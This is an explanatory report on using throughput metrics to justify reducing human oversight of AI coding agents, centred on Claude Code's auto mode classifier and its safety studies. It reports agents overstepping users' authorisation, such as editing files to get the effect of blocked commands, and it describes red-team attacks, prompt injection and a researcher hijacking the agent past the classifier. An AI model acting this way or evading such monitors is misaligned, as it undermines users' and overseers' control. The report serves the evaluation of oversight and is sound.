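# Using productivity metrics to justify less human oversight of AI agents

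## What is counted, and where people check the work of AI agents

Productivity metrics in software development are counts and timings of programmers' work, such as the number of changes a team adds to its code each week. Companies have collected them for decades. Coding agents now do much of this work. These are AI systems that edit files, run commands and propose changes by themselves, unlike assistants that suggest code as a person types. Teams that adopt agents often report steep rises in output, and some companies have cited such a rise when they removed a form of human oversight, meaning a point at which a person could stop or correct the agent. Whether the rise supports removing that oversight depends on what the metric counts and what the person was there to stop.

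Most of the evidence comes from software because people use agents most there and can easily count the agents' output. The usual unit is the pull request, a proposed change that its author submits for checking before anyone merges it into the main codebase. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), the code-hosting site GitHub counted 110 million pull requests in September 2026 that began as an agent's draft, more than 40% of the month's total. The share in March was 17%.

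### The path of one change

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix an invoice page that prints the day and month in the wrong order. Even if the fix is only ten lines long, several people can stop it before it reaches a customer, and what each can stop depends on when they look.

The developer can first ask for a plan. In the plan mode of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and it ordinarily cannot edit the source code until the developer approves. If the agent proposes to change a date function that the shipping labels also use, the developer can send the plan back before the agent writes any code.

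While working, an agent may ask for approval of individual actions through permission prompts. In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or access the network. In auto mode, a second AI model reviews the actions instead. Permission prompts guard against harm that happens while the agent is working, such as deleting a folder or sending a file to an outside server. Reviewing the finished code would be too late to prevent such harm and might not reveal it.

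The agent then opens a pull request. On GitHub this normally starts workflows, which are automated jobs that build the software and run its tests. For pull requests from Copilot, GitHub's own agent, the workflows wait by default until a person clicks a button, because workflows can hold passwords and access tokens. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* advises inspecting the change before clicking. Since March 2026, GitHub has let administrators turn off this human check to save time. *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026) explains that waiting for approval delays the test results, and that some teams may want to work faster "despite the risks".

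Automated tests can block a merge while nobody is watching if an administrator has made them compulsory. GitHub's *About protected branches* lists successful, skipped and neutral as acceptable results for a compulsory check, so a skipped test satisfies the rule. An administrator can also let a change merge without first bringing it up to date with the main codebase, in which case it may pass its tests alone and then clash with a colleague's work. The tests also depend on somebody's earlier judgement about what to test. If nobody wrote a test for invoice dates, the invoice fix can pass every test and still be wrong.

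The next check is code review, in which someone other than the author reads a proposed change before it merges. The reviewer can approve the change or ask for corrections. Repository settings can require a certain number of approvals, or approval from a named owner for particular files. A reviewer can notice that code runs correctly but is still a bad idea, perhaps because it solves the wrong problem or creates a security vulnerability. When Copilot wrote the change, approval from the developer who assigned the task does not count towards the required number, so a second person has to review it.

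That second reader no longer has to be human. In September 2026, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that an AI reviewer's approval could count towards the requirement. The option is off by default, and administrators can limit it to chosen files. AI review was already common. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders by the publisher LeadDev. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that the same agents wrote. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the survey, so the exact percentage deserves some caution. Still, when a company describes its changes as "reviewed", it may not mean that a person read them.

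A change can merge automatically as soon as it meets the conditions. By default, though, administrators can bypass the conditions, and anyone with write access can dismiss an unavailable reviewer's objection. Some companies also let selected changes merge without human review.

Once new code is released to users, people can no longer prevent a fault and can only limit how long it lasts. Engineers call a fault that passed every check an escaped defect, and they call undoing a merged change a revert. As the number of changes grows, it becomes more important for a company to notice and undo bad ones quickly. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), Spotify's monthly merged changes more than doubled with AI-assisted development, and the company responded by reworking its testing, monitoring and capacity to roll changes back.

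### What the measures count

The first five measures below track throughput, or activity that companies report alongside it. The last four track what happens after a change merges. All nine can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to improvements in the software.

| Measure | What it counts | What else can move it |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | Lines that people or agents add or change in a period | Wordier code |
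| Commits | Saved sets of edits, of which one pull request may hold many | Saving more often |
| Pull requests merged | Proposed changes that enter the main codebase, usually per developer or per week | Splitting one change into several |
| Time to merge | Time from opening a pull request to merging it | A lighter review, or none |
| Share of code written by AI | Percentage of new code that a company attributes to AI | A broader idea of "written by" |
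| Change failure rate | Share of releases that need immediate intervention, such as a rollback or an urgent fix | Many trivial releases in the total |
| Reverts | Merged changes that somebody later undoes | A habit of patching faults instead of undoing them |
| Incidents | Events in which the running service fails or degrades | A new threshold for reporting |
| Recovery time | Time to restore service after a failed release | A change in which failures qualify |

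The share of code written by AI is the least precisely defined of these measures, and it doesn't show whether the code was worth having. Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, put the share at 75% of the company's new code in April 2026, up from 25% in 2024. The software company Sonar surveyed 1,149 technology professionals and found an average of 42% for 2025, but it asked about code that AI "generated or significantly assisted". EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026) compares the two numbers and concludes that they track different work.

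A failure rate needs to be reported with a total. If 5% of releases fail and a team goes from 100 releases a week to 200, weekly failures rise from five to ten while the rate stays at 5%.

The size of the productivity gain also depends on which stage of development a company counts. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites estimates by Demirer and colleagues, based on data from more than 100,000 GitHub developers. After autonomous agents arrived, commits rose by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by 30%. A company could truthfully advertise any of these figures. Releases are the closest of the three to the user and rose the least, which suggests that much of the extra code is delayed, combined or abandoned before release.

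The number of lines of code can grow without a matching rise in value. *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026), an interview and survey study, describes one organisation that went from about four million lines of AI-generated code a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase in the annual rate. The participant who described it could not put a monetary value on those lines, and thought the count was useful as a warning signal but a poor basis for judging anyone's performance.

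### Why engineers distrusted output counts before AI

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra voiced this distrust in *On the cruelty of really teaching computing science* (1988), where he complained that managers who measured programmers by lines per month were encouraging insipid code. He said that people who insisted on counting lines should regard them as "lines spent", because somebody has to maintain the code. Greg Wilson's *Twelve Ways to Be Wrong About AI-Assisted Coding* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who replaces 2,000 tangled lines with 200 clean ones, which improves the software but counts as negative output when measured in lines.

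At Microsoft, pull requests per developer rose by more than 20% in the first two months of compulsory remote work in 2020, according to *EngThrive* (2026). AI agents played no part in this increase. Qualitative research from the same period found that some developers were close to burnout, which a count of pull requests cannot measure.

Counts become less reliable once people know they are being judged by them. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when officials use it for control. The popular form of Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. In software, the easiest way to meet a target is to split the work. The developer with the invoice fix could triple the count by submitting the corrected function, its test and a tidied comment as three pull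 requests. Many good teams prefer small changes because they are easier to review and undo, but splitting still raises the count for the same work, and agents make it almost effortless. The consultancy Thoughtworks, in *Coding throughput as a measure of productivity* (2026), reports developers generating "AI busywork" to meet targets for AI use.

Two frameworks grew out of this dissatisfaction. Nicole Forsgren and five co-authors published SPACE in 2021. The name stands for satisfaction and well-being, performance, activity, communication and collaboration, and efficiency and flow. Lines of code, commits and merges all fall under activity. Forsgren and her co-authors recommend drawing on at least three of the five dimensions and including at least one measure of how people perceive the work. Engineering Enablement's *Five years later* recounts the group's 2026 reunion, where Jenna Butler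 said that lines of code and pull request counts were resurfacing with AI. Chandra Maddila added that one developer with a swarm of agents can now produce an extraordinary volume of pull requests.

DORA, short for DevOps Research and Assessment, is a research programme that has studied software teams since 2014. It pairs throughput with instability so that nobody reports speed alone. In *DORA's software delivery performance metrics*, Harvey defines the throughput measures as the time a change takes to get from a commit to live use, the frequency of releases, and the time to recover from a failed release. The instability measures are the change failure rate and the rework rate, which is the share of releases that are unplanned and follow from an incident. In *A history of DORA's software delivery metrics*, Harvey (2026) explains that DORA narrowed recovery time in 2023 to failures caused by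 a software change, leaving out events such as a data centre outage. A company that compares its recovery times from before and after that revision may be comparing two different things.

DORA has repeatedly found that fast teams also tend to be stable. This finding compares different teams, so it doesn't show that a team will stay stable if it speeds up. Harvey recommends small changes because they help both speed and stability, but a team that speeds up by dropping a check doesn't have that reason to expect stability. DORA's 2025 study, as *Beyond Code Generation* reports it, associated AI adoption with higher throughput and lower stability, but the study was observational and cannot show that AI caused either.

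### From more output to less checking

A company removes a human check on its AI agents, sees the number of merged pull requests rise, and uses the increase to justify leaving the check off.

The case for less oversight is a reasonable one, because checking takes people's time and agents have filled the review queue. In the LeadDev survey, 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. A slow check by reviewers who do not fully understand the changes may well not be worth the time it takes. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) studied 718 firms and also found a bottleneck at review, with reviews taking longer after firms adopted agents. But reviewers also sent a larger share of changes back for revision, which suggests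 that they were finding things to object to.

A rise in output after a team drops review doesn't show whether the review was useful, because output would probably rise either way. Time to merge includes the wait for a reviewer, so it falls when review is removed. The number of merges can rise more when the reviewers were more useful. If agents open 100 pull requests a week and reviewers reject 20 of them, always with good reason, dropping review raises merges from 80 to 100, a gain of 25%. If reviewers reject nothing, dropping review adds no merges except through the hours it frees.

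So the argument needs other premises, which companies seldom state:

- The gain is real. The extra merges have to contain more useful work, and the new rule has to have caused them, as opposed to smaller pull requests, a busier season or a batch of new hires. Thoughtworks offers a partial test: if changes do not reach users sooner or more often, faster code generation has not produced a better outcome.
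- Failures do not rise by more than the gain is worth. This takes a judgement about severity as well as a count, since a misprinted date and a leak of customer records are each one failure. It also takes time, because some faults surface months after the merge.
- The check was catching little, or something else now catches what it caught.

A flat incident count does not establish that last premise. A reviewer may have been stopping serious faults so rare that a quarter could pass without one even if nobody were reviewing. Reviewers stop some problems that would not be counted as incidents, such as an awkward design that slows the next change or a security hole that nobody has exploited yet. The substitute must also catch the kinds of faults that the old check caught. Better tests might make up for a hurried review of the invoice fix, but they would not stop a command that deletes the developer's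 files before the tests have run.

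## Separating the productivity claim from the safety claim: Claude Code's auto mode

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. In this mode, an AI classifier reviews actions in place of the user, so most Claude Code users would no longer be asked to approve each one. The announcement included both a productivity figure and a set of safety tests.

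Anthropic had been more cautious in March, when *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as an optional preview and recommended using it in isolated environments. It presented auto mode as a safer choice for people who would otherwise turn off permission prompts altogether. By August, Anthropic was claiming that auto mode matched or beat manual review on every measure it had tested. On 22 October it said most Claude apps on the same three plans would get the same default the following week. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto as the starting mode for interactive Claude Code sessions on every plan as of 12 November. Scripted runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law.

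### What the classifier checks

Many of the agent's actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set for particular commands, then allows read-only actions and nearly all edits to files inside the project. The actions that do reach the classifier are mostly shell commands, which can run programs or delete files, and network requests.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that judges actions in two stages. A quick first pass gives a yes-or-no answer, with instructions to block when in doubt. If it flags an action, the model reasons through the same evidence before deciding. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's own employees, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, while the two stages together blocked 0.4%. Anthropic accepted more missed dangers in exchange for far fewer interruptions. On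 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, adding the second stage raised the share of missed actions from 6.6% to 17%.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and must judge from these whether the user authorised the action. Anthropic withholds the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also withholds the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might hide instructions. A request to "clean up old branches", for example, does not clearly authorise deleting branches on a shared server. In one incident inside Anthropic, somebody asked for read-only access to billing, and the classifier blocked Claude when it chose a role with full administrative control.

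When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to prompting the user. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on.

Anthropic still recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve real customers. Its documentation also warns against replacing review with auto mode on sensitive operations. Some of its customers work this way. *Running auto mode in production*, an Anthropic article (Vorwerck, 2026), describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who verifies each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure. An engineer at the self-driving company Nuro uses auto mode for all his own coding, but switches out of it when Claude reviews a pull request on his behalf.

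### The 25% figure

Anthropic makes the productivity claim in one sentence of the August announcement, saying that among Team and Enterprise adopters, auto mode users ship about 25% more pull requests. It doesn't identify the comparison group, which could be colleagues who kept the prompts, the same people before they switched, or users at other companies. It also doesn't state the period it measured, whether it adjusted for team size, or whether "ship" means opened or merged. It gives no rate of defects, reverts or rework for the extra pull requests.

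Anthropic published the figure a week before the default changed, so the users it covers were using auto mode because they or their administrators had chosen it. The figure may therefore reflect a selection effect, a difference between groups that comes from who entered them. The Nuro engineer, for example, had started building his own version of auto mode before Anthropic released one, and he usually runs three or four sessions in parallel. He would probably open more pull requests than most of his colleagues whatever mode he used. At Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, the administrators chose auto mode for all 550 employees, but the company also built standard workflows for its agents, so a rise in output there could come from the mode or the workflows.

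Some of the gain is probably real, because an agent isn't working while it waits for approval. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. But if that figure is right and pull requests rose by only 25%, this suggests that approval prompts were not the main limit on output.

Even if the 25% is real and auto mode caused all of it, that wouldn't show that auto mode is a sensible way to run an agent. Claude Code also has a bypass mode, which turns off nearly all prompts and has no classifier. It interrupts people even less, so it should lead to at least as many pull requests, but Anthropic calls it unsafe in most situations. A company that looked only at output would have no reason to prefer auto mode to bypass mode.

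### The paid testers

Anthropic's main safety evidence compares people and the classifier on the same dangerous commands. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

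The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also gives the number of commands on which the two disagreed, so readers can calculate the full table.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A gap of 800 to 6 is far too large to be due to chance. The table also shows that keeping the prompts as a backup to the classifier would hardly have helped in this study. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both checks would have raised the total caught from 937 to 943, or from 89.0% to 89.6%.

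The testers also got worse with repetition, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with people approving prompts out of habit. But 17% is already very low, so fatigue within a session can't be the whole explanation.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing at stake. A person connected to a live customer database might read more carefully, but that person may also have clicked through thousands of prompts in the past month, which would make them less careful. The study can't show how much real stakes matter.

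The choice of commands may also have inflated the classifier's results. When Anthropic examined the classifier's earlier misses, it found that in most of them the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged the user's consent, treating a remark as permission for more than the user meant. A dangerous command inserted into an unrelated coding task probably raises few doubts about consent.

Anthropic also doesn't give a false alarm rate for this study, and a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 0.4% rate from March is somewhat reassuring, although it comes from an earlier version and from Anthropic's own staff. About 10% of sessions at Gusto included a block, which Anthropic treats as evidence that the classifier is useful. That may be right, but a count of blocks doesn't show how many of the blocked actions were dangerous.

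### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic examined real-world sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, all from accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. An AI model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. A severity of 7 meant something like deleting rows from a production database. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm rated 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested.

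These are real users with something to lose, which makes up for the main weakness of the tester study. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. If there were equal numbers of manual and auto sessions, and the safety systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto sessions, the published rates would mean 63 harmful manual sessions and 72 harmful auto sessions. Auto mode would then look safer by percentage despite having more harmful sessions.

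People also chose their own modes, and some chose according to how dangerous the work was. The Gusto engineer goes back to checking by hand when he works on production systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more production-level accidents even if manual approval is the better check. Auto mode sessions tend to run longer, which creates a bias in the opposite direction because each session has more chances to go wrong. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which effect is larger without the underlying numbers.

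Grading by a model adds some further error, but this matters less for the comparison unless the model systematically graded one mode more leniently. For instance, it might have treated a user's click on "approve" as a request for the action, which would favour manual approval.

### Deliberate attacks

Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to try to get harmful actions past the classifier. Apollo spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, and Anthropic then strengthened the classifier. Apollo tested it again, including on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the unseen attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, seen and unseen, the miss rate fell from 12% to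 7%.

The result on the unseen attacks is the more useful of the two because it shows that Anthropic did more than patch the examples it was given. The 7% figure is less certain because it includes attacks that Anthropic had studied, and the company says it should not be read as a miss rate for ordinary use. Apollo's tests show that the classifier improved, but they did not include human reviewers, so we can't tell from them whether it performs better than a person.

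A different company, Trajectory Labs, tested prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent will read. It tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Anthropic's latest models were almost as resistant in bypass mode, where attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time on average, so most of the resistance came from the models and the classifier can have contributed very little in this test.

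Trajectory Labs had also tuned its attacks against an older Claude model, and an attacker who tunes attacks against the current system can do better. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got Claude Code to run his code in auto mode in 60% to 80% of a small number of attempts. He reported this to Anthropic, which replied, in his paraphrase, that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier behind it, "not a security guarantee".

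### Tests that Anthropic did not commission

The 17% miss rate from March came from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly have been from about 10% to 30%. Anthropic also published a 5.7% miss rate on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders. Independent researchers have since found much higher miss rates on harder tasks.

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, wrote 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised, partly because 36.8% of all actions that changed something were edits to project files, which the classifier does not check. When the agent could not find the proper command, it often edited a file to get the same effect. Even among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and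 blocked 31.9% of the legitimate ones. Ji and colleagues chose ambiguous requests on purpose and say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%. The result does show how much the classifier depends on people giving precise instructions.

Auto mode is also weaker when the danger lies outside the text of the command. For example, a developer might ask an agent to clear out temporary files and rebuild the software. The same short command can delete only temporary files in one project but source code in another, depending on a file it reads when it runs. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 682 tasks with varied risks and found harm in 14.8% of them, compared with 19.7% for an agent that needed no approval. On 102 further tasks with the harm hidden inside a tool, the figures were 62.7% and 71.6%. The study used other companies' models as both the agent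 and the classifier, so its results are a better guide to auto mode's design than to the product Anthropic sells.

A person answering permission prompts would have much the same problem, because the prompt shows the same command. Wu and colleagues built an alternative that runs each command in an isolated copy of the project, checks what changed, and decides whether to keep the result. When it replaced Claude Code's built-in classifier, harm fell from 14.8% to 10.0% on the mixed tasks and from 62.7% to 6.9% on the hidden ones. A company that wants to remove permission prompts therefore has stronger options than a classifier that reads commands.

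In *Ajar*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2026) measured how much approval systems let an agent do beyond what its task required, using office, travel and banking tasks instead of programming. When unnecessary actions were weighted by their potential harm, auto mode allowed about 30% of them, while four other systems allowed between 8% and 13%. But auto mode refused at most 2.5% of legitimate actions, while each of the other four refused at least 5%. That fits the choice Anthropic made in March, when it gave up some protection to avoid blocking legitimate work.

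None of these three studies included human reviewers, so they don't overturn Anthropic's claim that the classifier outperforms a typical person responding to a permission prompt. But they make it hard to treat 89% as a general measure of how much danger auto mode stops.

### What the prompts were worth

Anthropic's best argument for the change is that manual approval had already stopped working for many people. Users approved 97% of permission prompts. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because attentive users would do the same if 97% of the commands were fine. But many users were also avoiding the prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, and 62% of users had used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. Nearly half of the active command-line users had written standing rules to allow shell commands, and many of those rules were broad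 enough to let almost anything run.

Auto mode sets those very broad rules aside, so the classifier examines commands that used to run without review. This adds a check for these users and for anyone who switches from bypass mode. But the new default doesn't override a mode the user has already chosen, including bypass, and Anthropic asks at most once about switching. The default mainly affects people who had never chosen a mode and were still answering prompts, so the relevant comparison is with manual approval.

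For most of those people doing routine work, the classifier is probably the better check. The tester study would have to be wrong by a very large margin to reverse that. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) similarly accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but he noted that it still missed 11% of dangerous commands and wanted more independent confirmation. He prefers to run agents where they can't reach data or tools that could cause harm.

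Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was "arguably a regression" for someone who does read every prompt, and nothing it published in August tests that. The tester study averages results over people who mostly weren't reading the prompts. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently pay attention when checks are less frequent and concern something they have a view on. Some of those rejections will be about taste rather than safety, but the figure is a good reason to keep approving plans after the prompts for individual commands are removed.

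The decision therefore has to rest on the safety claim. Anthropic's argument that a classifier protects people better than habitual clicking doesn't depend on the 25% figure, and without the safety tests, that figure would support bypass mode as well as it supports auto mode.

Even the safety tests cover only what an agent does while it is working, not the quality of its code. If the agent fixing the invoice page made an edit that broke the shipping labels, the classifier would not have checked it, because the file is inside the project. Anthropic skips such edits on the grounds that people can review them later through version control, which records every change. In arguing for auto mode, Anthropic is therefore assuming that somebody still reads the code. Adobe and Nuro, two customers in its announcement, have their agents hand finished pull requests to engineers for review.

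Auto mode only partly protects that later review. By default, the classifier stops Claude from merging a pull request that no human has approved. In March, Anthropic said the classifier would also block pushes directly to the main branch, which add code without a pull request. Its current documentation lists these pushes as allowed, although a repository's own protection rules still apply. If a company without such rules turns on auto mode to avoid permission prompts, some of its agents' code could reach the main codebase without any review.

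## Testing whether the throughput gain is real

A team can do no more work than before and still report a gain as large as the 25% that Anthropic claimed for auto mode. To rule this out, a reader needs to know which people the company compared, which months it measured, and whether a pull request represented as much work at the end of those months as at the start.

Suppose a team merges 100 pull requests a week. If its developers begin splitting one in four of them into two, the weekly count rises to 125, although the team writes the same code. The count can also rise because the added work is easier. With agents, chores such as updating a software library take very little effort, and a team that adds 25 of them to its usual 100 changes has done more work, but much less than 25% more. A company can partly guard against both problems by reporting the size of its pull requests and the kinds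 of task they cover.

Suppose five developers on a team each merge ten pull requests a week and the other five each merge eight. If the faster five are the first to try an agent, a comparison of users with non-users shows a gain of 25% even if the agent changed nobody's output. If the company instead compares the same people before and after they switched, timing can distort the result. A developer who plans a feature in March and writes it in April will merge more in April with any tool, and people often take up a new tool just when they have a lot of code to write. A gain in the first few weeks may also fade.

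Companies can avoid most of these problems by choosing at random who gets the tool. Keen developers then end up in both groups, and a busy season affects both equally. But random assignment doesn't make pull requests a consistent unit of work. If the tool leads people to split the same work into more pull requests, the experiment will still record a gain.

### Field experiments at three companies

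Three companies ran experiments of this kind in 2022 and 2023 with GitHub Copilot, which at the time only suggested code as a developer typed. Cui, Demirer and colleagues analysed the results in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (2025), which *Management Science* published in 2026. Microsoft offered Copilot to about half of 1,746 developers. Accenture offered it to 61% of 320 developers in Southeast Asia. An unnamed electronics manufacturer invited all 3,054 developers in its experiment to use the tool, but in a random order, so some teams had it six weeks before others.

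Two weeks into the Microsoft experiment, only 8.5% of the developers with access had signed up, and reminder emails months later raised the share to 42.5%. Comparing users with non-users would have reintroduced the selection effect, so Cui and colleagues compared the groups as the companies had assigned them, then adjusted for the share of developers who took up the tool. For example, if a group with access completes 10% more pull requests than a group without, and 40% of its members use the tool, the estimated gain for those users is 25%.

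Across the three companies, developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests a week. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, which gives a plausible range of roughly 6% to 46%. Cui and colleagues also estimated the effect without using the random assignment, by tracking developers as they adopted Copilot and comparing them with those who had not. The table shows both estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

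| Company | Gain using random assignment | Gain without it |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 27% (13) | 8% (2) |
| Accenture | 18% (19) | 53% (9) |
| Electronics manufacturer | 54% (43) | 2% (2) |
| All three | 26% (10) | 6% (2) |

An analyst at Accenture who simply followed the adopters would have reported a 53% gain with a small standard error, even though the company's experiment can't rule out zero gain. At Microsoft, the same method would have understated the gain. The experimental estimates are noisy, so chance may explain part of these gaps, but the gaps don't support a simple rule such as halving whatever a company reports. A small standard error also doesn't remove the bias that arises if the groups differed from the start.

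Even the pooled 26% gain is uncertain. Only Microsoft's result is statistically distinguishable from zero on its own. Accenture had abandoned an earlier experiment after layoffs that affected 42% of the participants. The estimate from its incomplete data was a 39% fall in pull requests, with a standard error of 37 points. Including that experiment lowers the pooled gain to 21%.

Cui and colleagues assume that the amount of work in a pull request stays fairly stable within one organisation. This is reasonable for an autocomplete tool, because the developer still decides what to put in each pull request, but much less safe for an agent that opens pull requests by itself. Other measures in the same experiments changed quite differently. At Accenture, developers using Copilot compiled their code 92% more often, but the share of builds that succeeded fell by 17%. Developers may have been accepting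 suggestions and compiling to see whether the code worked. If Accenture had counted builds as output, it would have reported that output nearly doubled.

There is decent evidence that autocomplete raised the number of pull requests, especially for less experienced developers. We can't infer the effect of agents from these experiments. Microsoft also ended its experiment early because developers in the control group had heard about AI coding tools and wanted them, a problem that has since become much worse.

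### METR's trials and the shrinking control group

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has run two trials with experienced open-source developers (METR, 2026). The developers listed tasks they intended to do, and METR randomly decided for each one whether they could use AI. It measured the time taken on each task, so nobody could produce a gain by splitting pull requests.

The earlier trial, which ran from February to June 2025, became well known because AI made the developers slower. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but they believed it had sped them up by about 20%. The tools in that trial are now very old, so the slowdown is mostly of historical interest. The developers' misjudgement still matters, because many companies support their productivity claims with surveys in which employees estimate their own gains.

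METR began another study in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. For the returning developers, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For the new recruits, tasks took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero change, so neither result on its own establishes that AI made people faster.

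METR called its data unreliable and thought the estimates were probably too low, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI barely helped. The problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Among those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

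A trial can miss most of the time AI saves if developers leave out the tasks where it helps most. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 10 hours each by hand and 9.5 with AI, and two that take 20 hours each by hand and 2 with AI. AI cuts the total for all ten tasks from 120 hours to 80, a saving of a third. If the developer submits only the first eight, the trial finds a saving of 5%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove away more people who disliked working without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks for which METR had disallowed AI. Others ran several agents at once and worked on something else while they waited, which made it hard to report how long each task took. Some said they produced better documentation or more tests in one condition than in the other, so the hours reported for the two conditions did not always cover the same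 work.

After talking to participants, METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" for how much more. It is considering shorter, better-paid experiments, and trials that assign developers, rather than individual tasks, to AI or no AI. These trials would stop people choosing which tasks to submit, but would probably make it even harder to recruit participants.

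A company deciding whether to remove a check can run an easier experiment, in which both groups keep the same agents and only the oversight rule differs. Because nobody has to give up AI, developers have much less reason to drop out or hold back tasks.

### Output across whole companies

DX, which sells tools for measuring developer productivity, followed more than 400 engineering organisations over 16 months. *AI productivity gains* reports that use of AI tools rose by an average of 65%, while the number of pull requests rose by just under 8% at the median company. The mean increase was about 11%, and most companies saw increases between 5% and 15%. These figures update a preliminary estimate of 9.97% in DX's *AI productivity gains are 10%, not 10x*, which used data from November 2024 to February 2026. It excluded teams that set pull request targets for individual engineers, to avoid inflated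 counts.

DX studied whole organisations because the developers who used AI were often those who already wrote the most code. Comparing users with non-users can produce much larger numbers. On his personal website, Philipp Dubach describes research covering more than 10,000 developers in which teams with high AI adoption merged 98% more pull requests. Their reviews took 91% longer, and the DORA measures of delivery did not change. Selection can't explain all of the difference between 98% and 8%, because the two studies covered different companies and asked different questions. But it would produce this kind of gap if the teams keenest on AI were already prolific.

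DX's method also has weaknesses. It had no comparison group of companies that held their AI use steady, so hiring, layoffs and other changes during those 16 months could have affected the result. The companies were already using AI before November 2024, and the study can't capture whatever they had gained from it by then. The 8% gain is in the number of pull requests, regardless of their size. DX has a measure that adjusts for size and complexity, but it reported the plain count because that is what most companies discuss. Two commenters on the DX post said that pull requests had grown larger where they worked, and if that is common, the 8% figure understates the increase in code.

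When DX asked engineers why the gains were so modest, they most often said that writing code had not been their bottleneck. Brian Houck, a productivity researcher at Microsoft, has found that developers spend only about 14% of their time coding. If AI eliminated that 14% and nothing else changed, a developer would finish the same work in 86% of the time, a gain in output of about 16%. DX's typical range of 5% to 15% is just below that maximum.

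Houck has also found that developers produce about 40% more pull requests per hour of hands-on coding, though their total output has risen much less. A company could quote either number for the same developers. The per-hour figure would sound far more impressive but be less relevant to how quickly customers get new features.

The 16% ceiling applies only while one person does everything except the typing. Agents that complete whole tasks in parallel can raise output further, but someone still has to supply the requirements and check the results. Companies that want a bigger gain therefore have to look for it in the other 86% of the working day. Because that time includes code review, a company may be as tempted to remove oversight after a disappointing productivity figure as after an impressive one.

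### Anthropic's eightfold increase

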